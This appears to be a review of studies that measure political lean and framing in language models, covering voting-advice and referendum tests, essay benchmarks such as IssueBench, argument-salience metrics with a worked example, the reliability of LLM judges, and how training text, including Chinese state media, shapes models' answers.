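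Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to an imagined academic. That is plausible, but the 75% figure is weak support, because the models stated what the asker wanted just before giving their own answer and may only have described the answer they were about to give. The finding also doesn't make the lean disappear, since someone who asks a political question without mentioning a party gives the model much the same signal as a test that doesn't mention one.

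### Questionnaires and referendums in Europe

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) uses Swiss politics to check whether models' opinions about general proposals predict their decisions about specific laws. Barmettler prompted 66 models in German with the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who agree with them, and compared the models with 184 members of the lower house of parliament. The models clustered on the centre-left. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

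Barmettler then gave leading models a summary from the government's official booklet and had them vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. For the eight models in the comparison, agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only six points lower. Five of the eight agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a political lean.

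The comparison has some weaknesses. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two, which alone could change the agreement scores. The questionnaire prompts also included arguments for and against, whereas the summaries did not. And because the votes had already taken place, some models may have learned the results in training; GPT-5.4 matched the electorate on 47 of the 48 referendums. Still, different parties came out ahead in the two tests, which is a good reason not to read a questionnaire score as a forecast of what a model will favour.

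In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark gave tests that match voters with candidates to models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All the models' answers fell at the centre or to its left, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. However, when the researchers asked for party recommendations for invented voters, the models disproportionately often recommended three parties from across the political spectrum: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-of-centre Liberal Alliance. Some models never made the Conservatives or Venstre, another centre-right party, their first choice.

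### Thirty-word answers

The Washington Post test that Schaul reported in June 2026 used 30-word answers instead of multiple choice. The Post put more than two dozen questions about American politics to six models, told them to avoid the first person, and had a reporter score the answers by hand. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

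| Model | Company | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave the most exclusively right-leaning answers, including one on transgender rights, but it gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often.

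Chance doesn't explain these results, because the proportions stayed about the same when the Post asked every question five times. The Post used an OpenAI model to judge the repeats, and it agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. That shows the reporter's scheme was easy to apply, but not that it was the right one. The Decoder objects, in line with the accuracy-first view, that leaving out the right-leaning position isn't always a fault. That objection can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. For example, GPT-5.5 said that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision on corporate election spending should be overturned, while Gemini and Claude gave opposing views of it.

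OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Google's objection concerns only a few answers, since nearly all of Gemini's were two-sided. OpenAI's matters more, but in the statements in Schaul's report, neither company explains how it tried to reproduce the results. The Post published its code, so outsiders can repeat the test as long as the same models remain available. Anthropic did not dispute the results but said the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room to add context.

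### Essays on hundreds of issues

*IssueBench*, the largest of these tests, imitates requests for help with writing. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built it from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. From these they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), then combined the versions with the templates to make 2.49 million prompts.

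The researchers tested ten models in English on a smaller set of 1,000 templates, eight in November 2024 and two (Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) in July 2025. A Llama model graded each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Compared with human labels, it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

When the prompt was neutral, all ten models responded consistently to at least 70% of the issues. A response counted as consistent if at least half of a model's texts on an issue received the same grade. GPT-4o-mini's consistent response was neutral on 69 issues, positive on 67 and negative on 44. Some one-sidedness is welcome, such as in essays on domestic violence. GPT-4o-mini was neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it wrote positively about cutting carbon emissions and about gender-inclusive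 language, which divide Americans.

To measure party lean, Röttger and colleagues compared the models' texts on 20 of the issues with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans.

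Under this method, a neutral model can appear to lean towards one party. Democrats on the site were almost evenly split over the death penalty, at −0.04, so a neutral model would have counted as closer to them. The models were not neutral on this issue, however. They scored about −0.5, further towards opposition than either party's voters. The larger limits are that only 20 of the 212 issues had matching votes and that the website's visitors may not represent American voters.

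Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, ran a version of the test in English and Chinese, which offers a hint of how widely the results apply. They used 60 issues from American and Chinese news and four models, two from each country. A model's country of origin was the better predictor of how its stance varied on American governance and foreign policy. They call for measurements specific to each language and context.

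### The Swedish election

The same templates produced a different result in Sweden. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) translated 77 of them into Swedish and combined them with 107 proposals, nearly all from tools that help Swedes choose a party. The researchers collected about 148,000 texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, GPT Chat Latest and Grok 4.3 in July and August 2026, before the September election. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts on the IssueBench scale, but the researchers had not yet finished checking its grades against human ones.

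The study found no favoured party. On average, the Social Democrats, the largest party, were the closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) goes further than this result, since failing to detect a preference does not show that a model holds a middle position.

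The scoring would also have made a preference hard to detect. Each party's position on a proposal scored −2, −1, 1 or 2, while a neutral text scored 0. A model that wrote neutrally about everything would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. The actual distances were all within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

The "neutral" prompts were not very neutral either. One asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. With these prompts, no model mostly opposed any proposal, and the models sometimes supported conflicting ones. Excluding Grok, they wrote on average in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), which are politically opposed proposals. Much of this apparent support probably comes from the models doing what the prompts implied.

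Differences between models are more reliable, because all six received the same prompts. GPT mostly wrote neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model. Grok opposed the third legal gender and strongly supported the repeal. It was also much more favourable than the others to requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants. Overall, it was almost equally far from the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main party of the right.

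### News articles from balanced quotations

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, tested whether models would write balanced news from balanced material. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, ten invented interview statements on each of 31 topics. The mix ranged from one left-leaning and nine right-leaning statements to nine left-leaning and one right-leaning. The models wrote 10,850 articles, which GPT-4o classified by their headlines, quotations and narrative.

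When the statements were split five to five, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average, and most models produced more left-leaning than right-leaning ones. The models also attributed the opposite political view to the speaker in 33% to 38% of the quotations, even though the instructions forbade distortion.

The instructions described each model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral, which makes the shortage of neutral articles less surprising. The leftward lean is stronger evidence about the models, since nothing in the instructions favoured the left. But the lean was much weaker in the articles than in a forced choice. GPT-4o picked a left-leaning statement over a right-leaning one 98% of the time, yet 47% of its articles leaned right.

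### Why the results differ

The four writing tests differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Models and date | Country and language | Task | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IssueBench | Ten, 2024–25 | US, English | Essays, blogs and other texts | Llama 3.1 | Closer to Democrats on 17 of 20 issues |
| Yoo and Shin | Seven, published 2025 | No set country, English | News articles | GPT-4o | Few neutral articles, and more left than right from most models |
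| Schaul | Six, June 2026 | US, English | Answers of up to 30 words | A reporter | From 7% to 80% left-only answers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Six, July–August 2026 | Sweden, Swedish | Essays, posts and other texts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No party significantly closer |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of six in the Post's test but the most neutral of six in the Swedish test less than two months later. The two tests used different versions of GPT. The Swedish texts also had more room for the other side, at up to several hundred words, although Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time. The countries and their political centres differed too. Because all of these differed at once, we can't tell from the tests which mattered most.

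Forced choices tend to exaggerate a lean, because a model that is 55% inclined towards one side may pick it every time. The results for GPT-4o's news articles and the Swiss referendums suggest that a model's picks on general statements do not reliably predict its other output.

The *judge* can add its own lean. Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models to label about 1,000 news articles. The models often called neutral articles left-leaning, and they recognised 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. A judge that made these errors would report too much left-leaning text. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a compass study in 14 languages, also found that automated judges did not agree reliably on subjective properties. Judging whether a text supports a named proposal is easier, so the IssueBench grades are more trustworthy than labels of "left" and "right".

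The Post and the Swedish researchers both tested the models through developer interfaces, without the consumer apps' system prompts and memory of past conversations, so app users may get different answers. Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that the team wants to study the effect of past conversations next.

### What holds up

The left-of-centre lean on American issues is well supported. It appears in multiple-choice surveys, 30-word answers and long essays, and in models from American and Chinese companies. The tests have different flaws, so a single artefact is unlikely to explain all the results. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers promote as alternatives to "woke" AI, gave more left-only than right-only answers in June 2026. But the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a model can avoid the lean.

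The size of the lean is much less certain. On the Post's questions alone, it ranged from almost nothing to four answers in five. Outside the United States, the direction is uncertain too. Models leaned centre-left on Swiss and Danish questionnaires, took centrist positions on Swiss referendums, and showed no clear party preference in Sweden.

A new version of a model may also lean differently from the last one. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire, and six moved in each direction. Grok may have changed more. In IssueBench, Grok-3-mini wrote much like the other models in 2025, but a year later Grok 4.3 stood apart from them in a Swedish test, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in most of Convovo's forced choices before the midterms. These were different tests, so the results only suggest that Grok shifted to the right.

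All four writing tests used models from August 2026 or earlier, which companies have since replaced or updated. Convovo's study included the newer GPT-6.1 Sol but required models to choose a candidate, and Anthropic scored its newer models using its own test. These results are poor evidence of how current models explain an issue to someone who hasn't asked for a side.

A better test would put the same everyday questions to each company's app and developer interface in the same week, with and without a word limit. It would pair each proposal with its opposite, so that a model that agrees with everything would score zero. It would cover several countries in their own languages and use local opinion as the standard. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) suggests one such standard by comparing models' votes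 with those of real parliaments, though this again forces models to choose. People from each side would have to check the judge's labels, and researchers would have to repeat the test with every major release. Researchers would also need to measure how much weight each side gets, because an answer can earn the Post's "both sides" label by giving one side a single clause.

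## Measuring emphasis within an answer that mentions both sides

Counting the viewpoints in an answer gives a view the same score whether it gets a paragraph or half a sentence. OvertonBench's ratings can penalise the half-sentence, but they don't distinguish a view that was mentioned too briefly from one that was mentioned only to be rebutted. Researchers have to measure emphasis in the text itself to tell which happened.

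An early study of model-written headlines by Bang and colleagues measured content and wording separately. For content, they sorted the headlines by 15 general frames, such as economics, morality, and health and safety, and counted the people, places and groups named. For wording, they used a classifier to label each headline as positive, negative or neutral about each of these. On same-sex marriage, a small Llama 2 model mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model. Models that opposed the death penalty often mentioned Pope Francis and the families of murder victims, but the families could just as easily appear in an argument for executions. It is therefore hard to judge a text's slant from the names it mentions without also measuring its wording.

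The method compares models only with one another, because nobody has a neutral standard for which frames a headline should use. A headline also rarely has room for two sides, so it can't show how much emphasis a model gives each side.

### Which arguments an answer asserts

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured that division directly. They started from a fixed list of 243 arguments about proposals on 28 topics, 127 for and 116 against. They turned each proposal into a question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and asked eight models in English in July and August 2026. Each model was asked each question five times under each word limit (50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000) and five times with no limit. Two models refused some of the questions about prostitution or sex selection, which left 6,645 answers.

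A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then compared each answer with every argument on the topic's list. It marked an argument as *asserted* if the answer presented it without rejecting it, *dismissed* if the answer raised it only to counter it, and *absent* otherwise. Coverage is the share of a topic's arguments that an answer asserts.

### What survives a word limit

Coverage doesn't distinguish an argument that a model nearly always includes from one that it adds only when it has room. To separate them, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan looked at which arguments survived as the word limit shrank. They assigned each argument to one of four tiers for each model, using the four limits up to 200 words:

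- *Core*: the model asserts the argument in at least three of its five answers at every limit.
- *Contextual*: it does so at some limits but not others.
- *Marginal*: it asserts the argument at least once, but never in three of five answers.
- *Absent*: it never asserts the argument.

The technique comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025), which had 13 models summarise documents in 10 to 200 words and tracked which questions a reader could still answer from the shorter versions. In summaries of medical trials, the condition being treated appeared even at ten words, while the study design mostly appeared at 100 words or more. The models' priorities were consistent, but they matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly. The arguments a model keeps under a tight word limit are therefore the ones it reliably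 prioritises, but they may not be the ones a reader most needs.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that models cut less important material first. It tested, on nonpolitical subjects, how answers change when a model has stored a note that the user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84. Its coverage of items that the researchers considered critical to the user's decision fell from 88% to 70%, while its coverage of optional items fell proportionally much more, from 45% to 23%. Someone who asks for brevity may therefore lose important points without knowing it.

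On contested topics, each model's core was small, ranging from 13.4% of the listed arguments for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 22.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is one or two arguments on a typical topic with nine. Between a quarter and a third of the arguments were absent from every answer of up to 200 words. The size of the core partly reflects chance, because fewer arguments may appear in every condition when a model's answers vary more between attempts. A smaller core therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more selective.

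Longer answers covered more of the list, though no model's average coverage exceeded 58.4%. Answers of up to 100 words asserted 25% to 33% of the list, depending on the model, and answers of 300 to 500 words asserted 42% to 50%. At the 1,000-word limit, coverage differed between models mostly because some wrote more than others, since their coverage was much closer at equal lengths.

### Space, order and dismissal

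Two answers can make the same arguments but give them very different amounts of space. To measure this, the judge labels each sentence by its function. An *argument* sentence offers a reason for or against the proposal, an *editorial* sentence commits the answer to a position, and a *structural* sentence introduces or organises the material. Only words in argument sentences count towards an argument's space.

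The judge then assigns those words to the arguments they express. For an argument *a*, the number of words is

$$S(a)=\text{dist}_a+\sum_{s\ni a}\frac{\text{len}_s}{\text{owns}_s}$$

Here dist*ₐ* is the number of words that express only argument *a*. The sum is over the phrases *s* that *a* shares with other arguments, and each term is the phrase's length, len*ₛ*, divided by the number of arguments that share it, owns*ₛ*. In "Executions waste money and harm the poor", two arguments share the word "Executions". The argument about money has two words of its own, "waste money", and half of the shared word, so its *S* is 2.5. Connecting words, articles, hedges such as "might" and bare attributions such as "critics say" don't count. Dividing *S(a)* by the length of the whole answer gives the argument's share of the text.

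The researchers also record which side the first argument supports. Finally, they calculate *assertion asymmetry*, which is how much the split of space between the two sides changes when dismissed arguments are excluded.

### The arithmetic for one answer

The answer favouring abolition in the opening section raises three of the ten listed arguments about capital punishment. Tagging its words by hand under these rules gives:

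| Argument | Side | Verdict | Words that count | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions are irreversible | Abolition | Asserted | Courts, convict, innocent, people, no, court, can, undo, execution | 9 |
| The penalty fails to deter | Abolition | Asserted | 2012, National, Research, Council, review, found, no, sound, evidence | 9 |
| The penalty prevents crime | Retention | Dismissed | death, penalty, deters, murder | 4 |

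Coverage is two out of ten, or 20%. A strict judge might put it at 10%, because finding no sound evidence of deterrence is not the same as saying the penalty fails to deter.

The abolition side gets 18 words, about 22% of the answer, and the retention side gets four, about 5%. One way to express the division is to take the difference as a fraction of the total:

$$\frac{18-4}{18+4}=0.64$$

A score of 0 would mean that both sides got equal space, and 1 would mean that abolition got all of it. Without the dismissed argument, the calculation becomes (18 − 0)/(18 + 0) = 1, so the assertion asymmetry is 0.36 towards abolition. The first argument the answer lists, about irreversible mistakes, is also for abolition.

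These numbers depend on small tagging decisions. If the judge treated "2012 National Research Council review found" as a bare attribution, abolition would have 12 words instead of 18. The division would fall to 0.5 and the asymmetry would rise to 0.5. The direction would be the same, but a difference of this size in a single short answer means little.

The method also leaves out about three-fifths of the answer. The statements about the 145 countries that have abandoned executions, the 47 executions in the United States and the Gallup poll match none of the ten arguments, so they don't count toward either side. But much of the slant comes from these statements and from the phrase "kills prisoners", which the method also doesn't measure.

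A simpler scheme would catch some of this. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) has several judge models vote yes or no on four faults: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded or unequally hedged wording, omitting one side's arguments, and moralising beyond the evidence. The abolition answer probably has at least the second and third faults. But unlike word counts, yes-or-no labels can't show whether an answer is slightly or heavily lopsided.

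### What the eight models emphasised

To combine topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each debate on a libertarian–authoritarian social scale, a left–right economic scale, or both. Nineteen topics fit the social scale and nine the economic one. They then calculated each model's *tilt*, which is positive if the model favours libertarian or left-wing arguments. The list contains slightly more of those arguments, so even a model that treated every argument alike would have a small positive tilt. The table compares the models with this baseline:

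| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Space, social | Space, economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
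| GLM-5.2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| *Baseline* | *0.04* | *0.06* | *0.04* | *0.06* |

All eight models exceeded the baseline in every column. Under tight length limits, the models disproportionately kept libertarian and left-wing arguments, and in longer answers they also gave those arguments more space. The priority scores give core arguments three points, contextual ones two and marginal ones one, but other weightings barely changed the direction or the ranking.

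On coverage, Grok 4 was the only model whose economic tilt was below the baseline. It was 0.048 below, while the other seven models were between 0.075 and 0.181 above, so Grok 4 asserted left-wing economic arguments slightly less than a model with no preference would have. On priority and space, its economic tilt was above the baseline by less than one standard deviation across its own runs. These results are weak evidence that Grok 4 leans left on economics, although its social tilt is clear.

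If the paper reports space on the same scale as the worked example, GPT-4o gave left-wing arguments about 68% of the space for listed arguments on economic topics, and Grok 4 gave them about 53%. On social topics, the eight models gave libertarian arguments roughly 61% on average. These leans are noticeable but much weaker than the one in the abolition answer.

The order of arguments and the models' dismissals mostly favoured the same side. On social topics, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument, averaged across the models. The models dismissed opening arguments 9.6% of the time when they were authoritarian and 2.0% when they were libertarian. Removing all dismissed arguments shifted every model further towards the libertarian side, by 0.07 on average. This shift was small compared with the existing lean, so the models favoured one side mainly by giving it more space, and less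 by rebutting the other.

On economic topics, the models dismissed 5.4% of right-wing openings and 2.4% of left-wing ones. Removing dismissed arguments moved six models further left, but moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 very slightly right.

The models also differed in how much they editorialised. Editorial sentences made up 10% of the words in Grok 4's answers and 23% in those of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. These sentences include recommended compromises but not conclusions that leave the decision to the reader. The prompts may have encouraged verdicts, since they included questions about what "we" should do and referred to the answer as an essay.

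### How much depends on the list and the questions

The economic results are based on only nine topics, none of which concerns tax rates, the minimum wage or health care. The proposals that count as left-wing are to abolish intellectual property, ban private military companies, fight urbanisation, and subsidise journalism, space exploration and vocational education. The right-wing ones are to adopt austerity, adopt libertarianism and end affirmative action. A model that writes favourably about space exploration gets a left-wing score for it, though many conservatives would agree with what it wrote.

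The mix of questions also affects how often a model opens on each side. Six of the nine economic proposals are left-wing, so a model that always opened with the case for the proposal would open on the left 67% of the time, whatever its politics. The observed average of 57.3% therefore isn't evidence of an economic lean. On the social scale, ten proposals are libertarian and nine authoritarian, so the same habit could produce at most 53% libertarian openings. The observed figure was 62.5%, which makes the social result more convincing. The habit could also have inflated the economic figures for coverage and space, if models develop the proposed side more fully. Asking each question in reverse, for example whether to *keep* capital punishment, would help separate this habit from a political lean.

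Arguments for gun rights and homeschooling count as libertarian here, as do arguments for legal cannabis and assisted suicide, so "libertarian" doesn't mean "Democratic" either. A model could have a libertarian average while favouring different US parties' positions on different topics, so the average can't show which party its answers favour.

A fixed list of arguments makes answers comparable, but it determines what counts as an omission. This one contains a debater's summary of the main points on each side, so it can miss a new or specialised consideration. Every argument has the same weight, however many people hold it. The 58.4% figure means the models left out much of this list, but not necessarily much of the public debate.

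The method does not measure whether an argument is sound, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge. The capital punishment list includes the claims that executions prevent crime and that they fail to deter it, and that they save money and that they waste it. To reach 100% coverage, an answer would have to include all four claims without rejecting any. If it corrected the claim about deterrence by citing the National Research Council, the judge would probably mark that claim as dismissed, which would lower coverage and make the answer look more libertarian.

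Some of the models' dismissals may therefore be justified corrections. People who put accuracy before balance would want to know how many are justified before calling the gap between 9.6% and 2.0% a fault. The measure doesn't separate justified dismissals from unjustified ones, but researchers can use it to find the answers that should be checked. Unequal dismissal is harder to defend on questions of value, where neither side has made a factual mistake.

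### Framing in news summaries

Summaries pose a slightly different problem because the source limits what they can fairly include. *Frame In, Frame Out* (FIFO; Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 systems that reduced BBC News articles to a single sentence. In one example, a person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a system described a growing scandal over meat products. Both summaries could fit the facts, but calling them a scandal also tells readers how to judge them.

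Three OpenAI models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed, meaning that it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert on doubtful cases. In this sample, the experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had voted "framed" and 16.3% of those voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct the models' votes.

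After the correction, larger systems such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed stories more than the human summarisers did. The human rate was about 53% for political news, and nearly all the more capable systems exceeded it. For health and science it was 31%, and many of the larger systems exceeded that too. Some smaller systems had lower rates than people, but their summaries were often too poor to convey a clear interpretation, so the lower rates don't count in their favour.

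The correction makes the exact rates hard to compare. It applies the same two percentages to every system, so even a system that never framed anything would get a rate of at least 16.3%, and one that always did would get at most 77.8%. FIFO also records whether a summary is framed but not which side the framing favours, so its results neither support nor contradict the political lean reported in the study of argument salience.

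A human summary is also a debatable standard, since people frame stories too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) instead compared summaries of news interviews and product reviews with the original text, to see whether the tone had changed, such as from neutral to negative. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models tested changed the tone in about 15% of cases, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. These are old models, and tone is only one part of framing, but this approach avoids attributing a frame to the model when it was already in the source.

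### Can language models label framing reliably?

Nearly all these measurements use language models as judges. Researchers usually check these judges with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In the study of argument salience, two people checked Haiku's labels by independently labelling 200 pairs of an answer and an argument, marking whether the answer asserted the argument, dismissed it or omitted it. Haiku's kappa with each person was about 0.9, slightly higher than the 0.85 between the two people. For the functions of sentences, Haiku's labels agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other. Dismissals were the hardest to identify. Among the pairs that Haiku had marked as dismissed, the two people's labels matched on only 78%, and each person's labels matched Haiku's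 on about 80%. Errors on this scale would make a real difference between the sides harder to detect, but they would create a false one only if they were more common on one side.

The check on the word counts was weaker because the two people reviewed Haiku's tags instead of tagging the sentences themselves, and it is easier to accept plausible tags than to arrive at the same ones independently. They approved the tags for 88% and 89% of sentences. Haiku's instructions are also inconsistent, since they exclude articles such as "a" from an argument's words but include some in the worked examples. The inconsistency shouldn't favour one side much, but it adds noise to short answers.

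Evidence from other tasks suggests that clear instructions matter more than whether the labeller is human. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including Haiku. All but one older model agreed with three trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models disagreed most on texts that also divided the coders. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement for both people and models. But each task was a yes-or-no decision about a text, which is simpler than assigning every word to an argument.

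Identifying frames is harder. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, looked for seven frames in US news coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.63 with the lead author's labels, and two openly available models scored between 0.46 and 0.52. Two human coders had a kappa of 0.57 with each other at first and 0.84 after discussing their differences. The researchers tried to reproduce the benefits of discussion by giving a model feedback and further training, but it did not improve as much. These results are a reason to trust Haiku's verdicts on specific arguments more than a judge's verdict on whether a whole text is "framed".

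Judges that agree with each other can still share a bias, so high agreement doesn't show where the neutral point lies. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different companies, with pairwise kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. On a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning, they gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a left-leaning answer and −62.3 for a right-leaning one. The test used only one answer of each kind.

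Judges differ even more in strictness. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four judges all rated xAI's encyclopedia Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, but DeepSeek labeled 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. A single judge's comparisons are therefore safer to rely on than its absolute rates, and the same caution applies to the tilts calculated from Haiku's labels.

A judge can also misapply its instructions. When Amayuelas and colleagues compared three candidate judges for their study of neutrality across languages, a model from Cohere applied the rule on refusals backwards. A judge might also favour models from its own company, and Haiku graded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is made by the same company. In the same comparison, however, Gemini rated its own answers 0.45 percentage points less even-handed than the other two judges did.

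*Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures bias between countries, shows how to test a judge's own preferences. It repeated some of the grading with a second judge and with the countries' names hidden, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's scores. Hiding the names made little difference. Researchers could do something similar for argument salience by hiding or swapping the labels that show Haiku which side each argument supports, then checking whether it still dismisses authoritarian arguments more often than libertarian ones.

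## Where one-sided framing comes from

A model's answers can become slanted at any stage, from pretraining to the web search a chatbot runs just before it replies. The late stages are easy to test, because a researcher can change the system prompt or turn off web search and ask the same question again. Pretraining is much harder, because few people can afford to train a large model several times on different text, and most companies don't disclose their training text.

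### The politics of the training text

A cheaper experiment is to train an existing model further on partisan writing. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in 2023 with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using left-leaning and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' scores on the Political Compass Test generally moved a short way towards the politics of the new text. This suggests that partisan text can shift a model's political lean, but it doesn't show that the mixture of text used in ordinary pretraining causes the lean of ordinary models.

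*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined the mixture itself. The researchers chose three models with public training data that doesn't overlap (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia), sampled English documents from it, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
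|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| SFT-Mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO-Mix | OLMo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The real imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. In a separate count of news articles, based on each outlet's known politics, articles from left-leaning outlets outnumbered those from right-leaning outlets in three of the four pretraining collections.

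The two sides also wrote about different topics. Right-leaning documents focused on taxation, markets, Christianity and gun laws, and left-leaning ones on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing. A model could therefore learn a fuller case for the right on some topics and for the left on others, though the study didn't test this.

The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.88, but the average correlation among the pretraining collections themselves was 0.96, so a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The result is consistent with models absorbing the balance of opinion in English-language web writing but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't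 establish a cause.

### State media in the training text

The best experimental evidence on pretraining text concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public training collection drawn from the web, for long passages matching about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had either scripted or selected for an official app. About 1.6% of CulturaX's Chinese-language documents matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

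Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who excluded official sites from the training text would still include most of the government's wording.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Meta's Llama 2 13b on one of three sets of Chinese documents, which were news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave each version the same kind of English-language post-training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it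 was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

The matched news articles make this experiment better than one that simply adds partisan text, because they separate the effect of the government's wording from the effects of the language and the events covered. But Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so a small addition may have had an unusually large effect. Waight and colleagues say they can't tell how closely their experiment imitates the training of commercial models.

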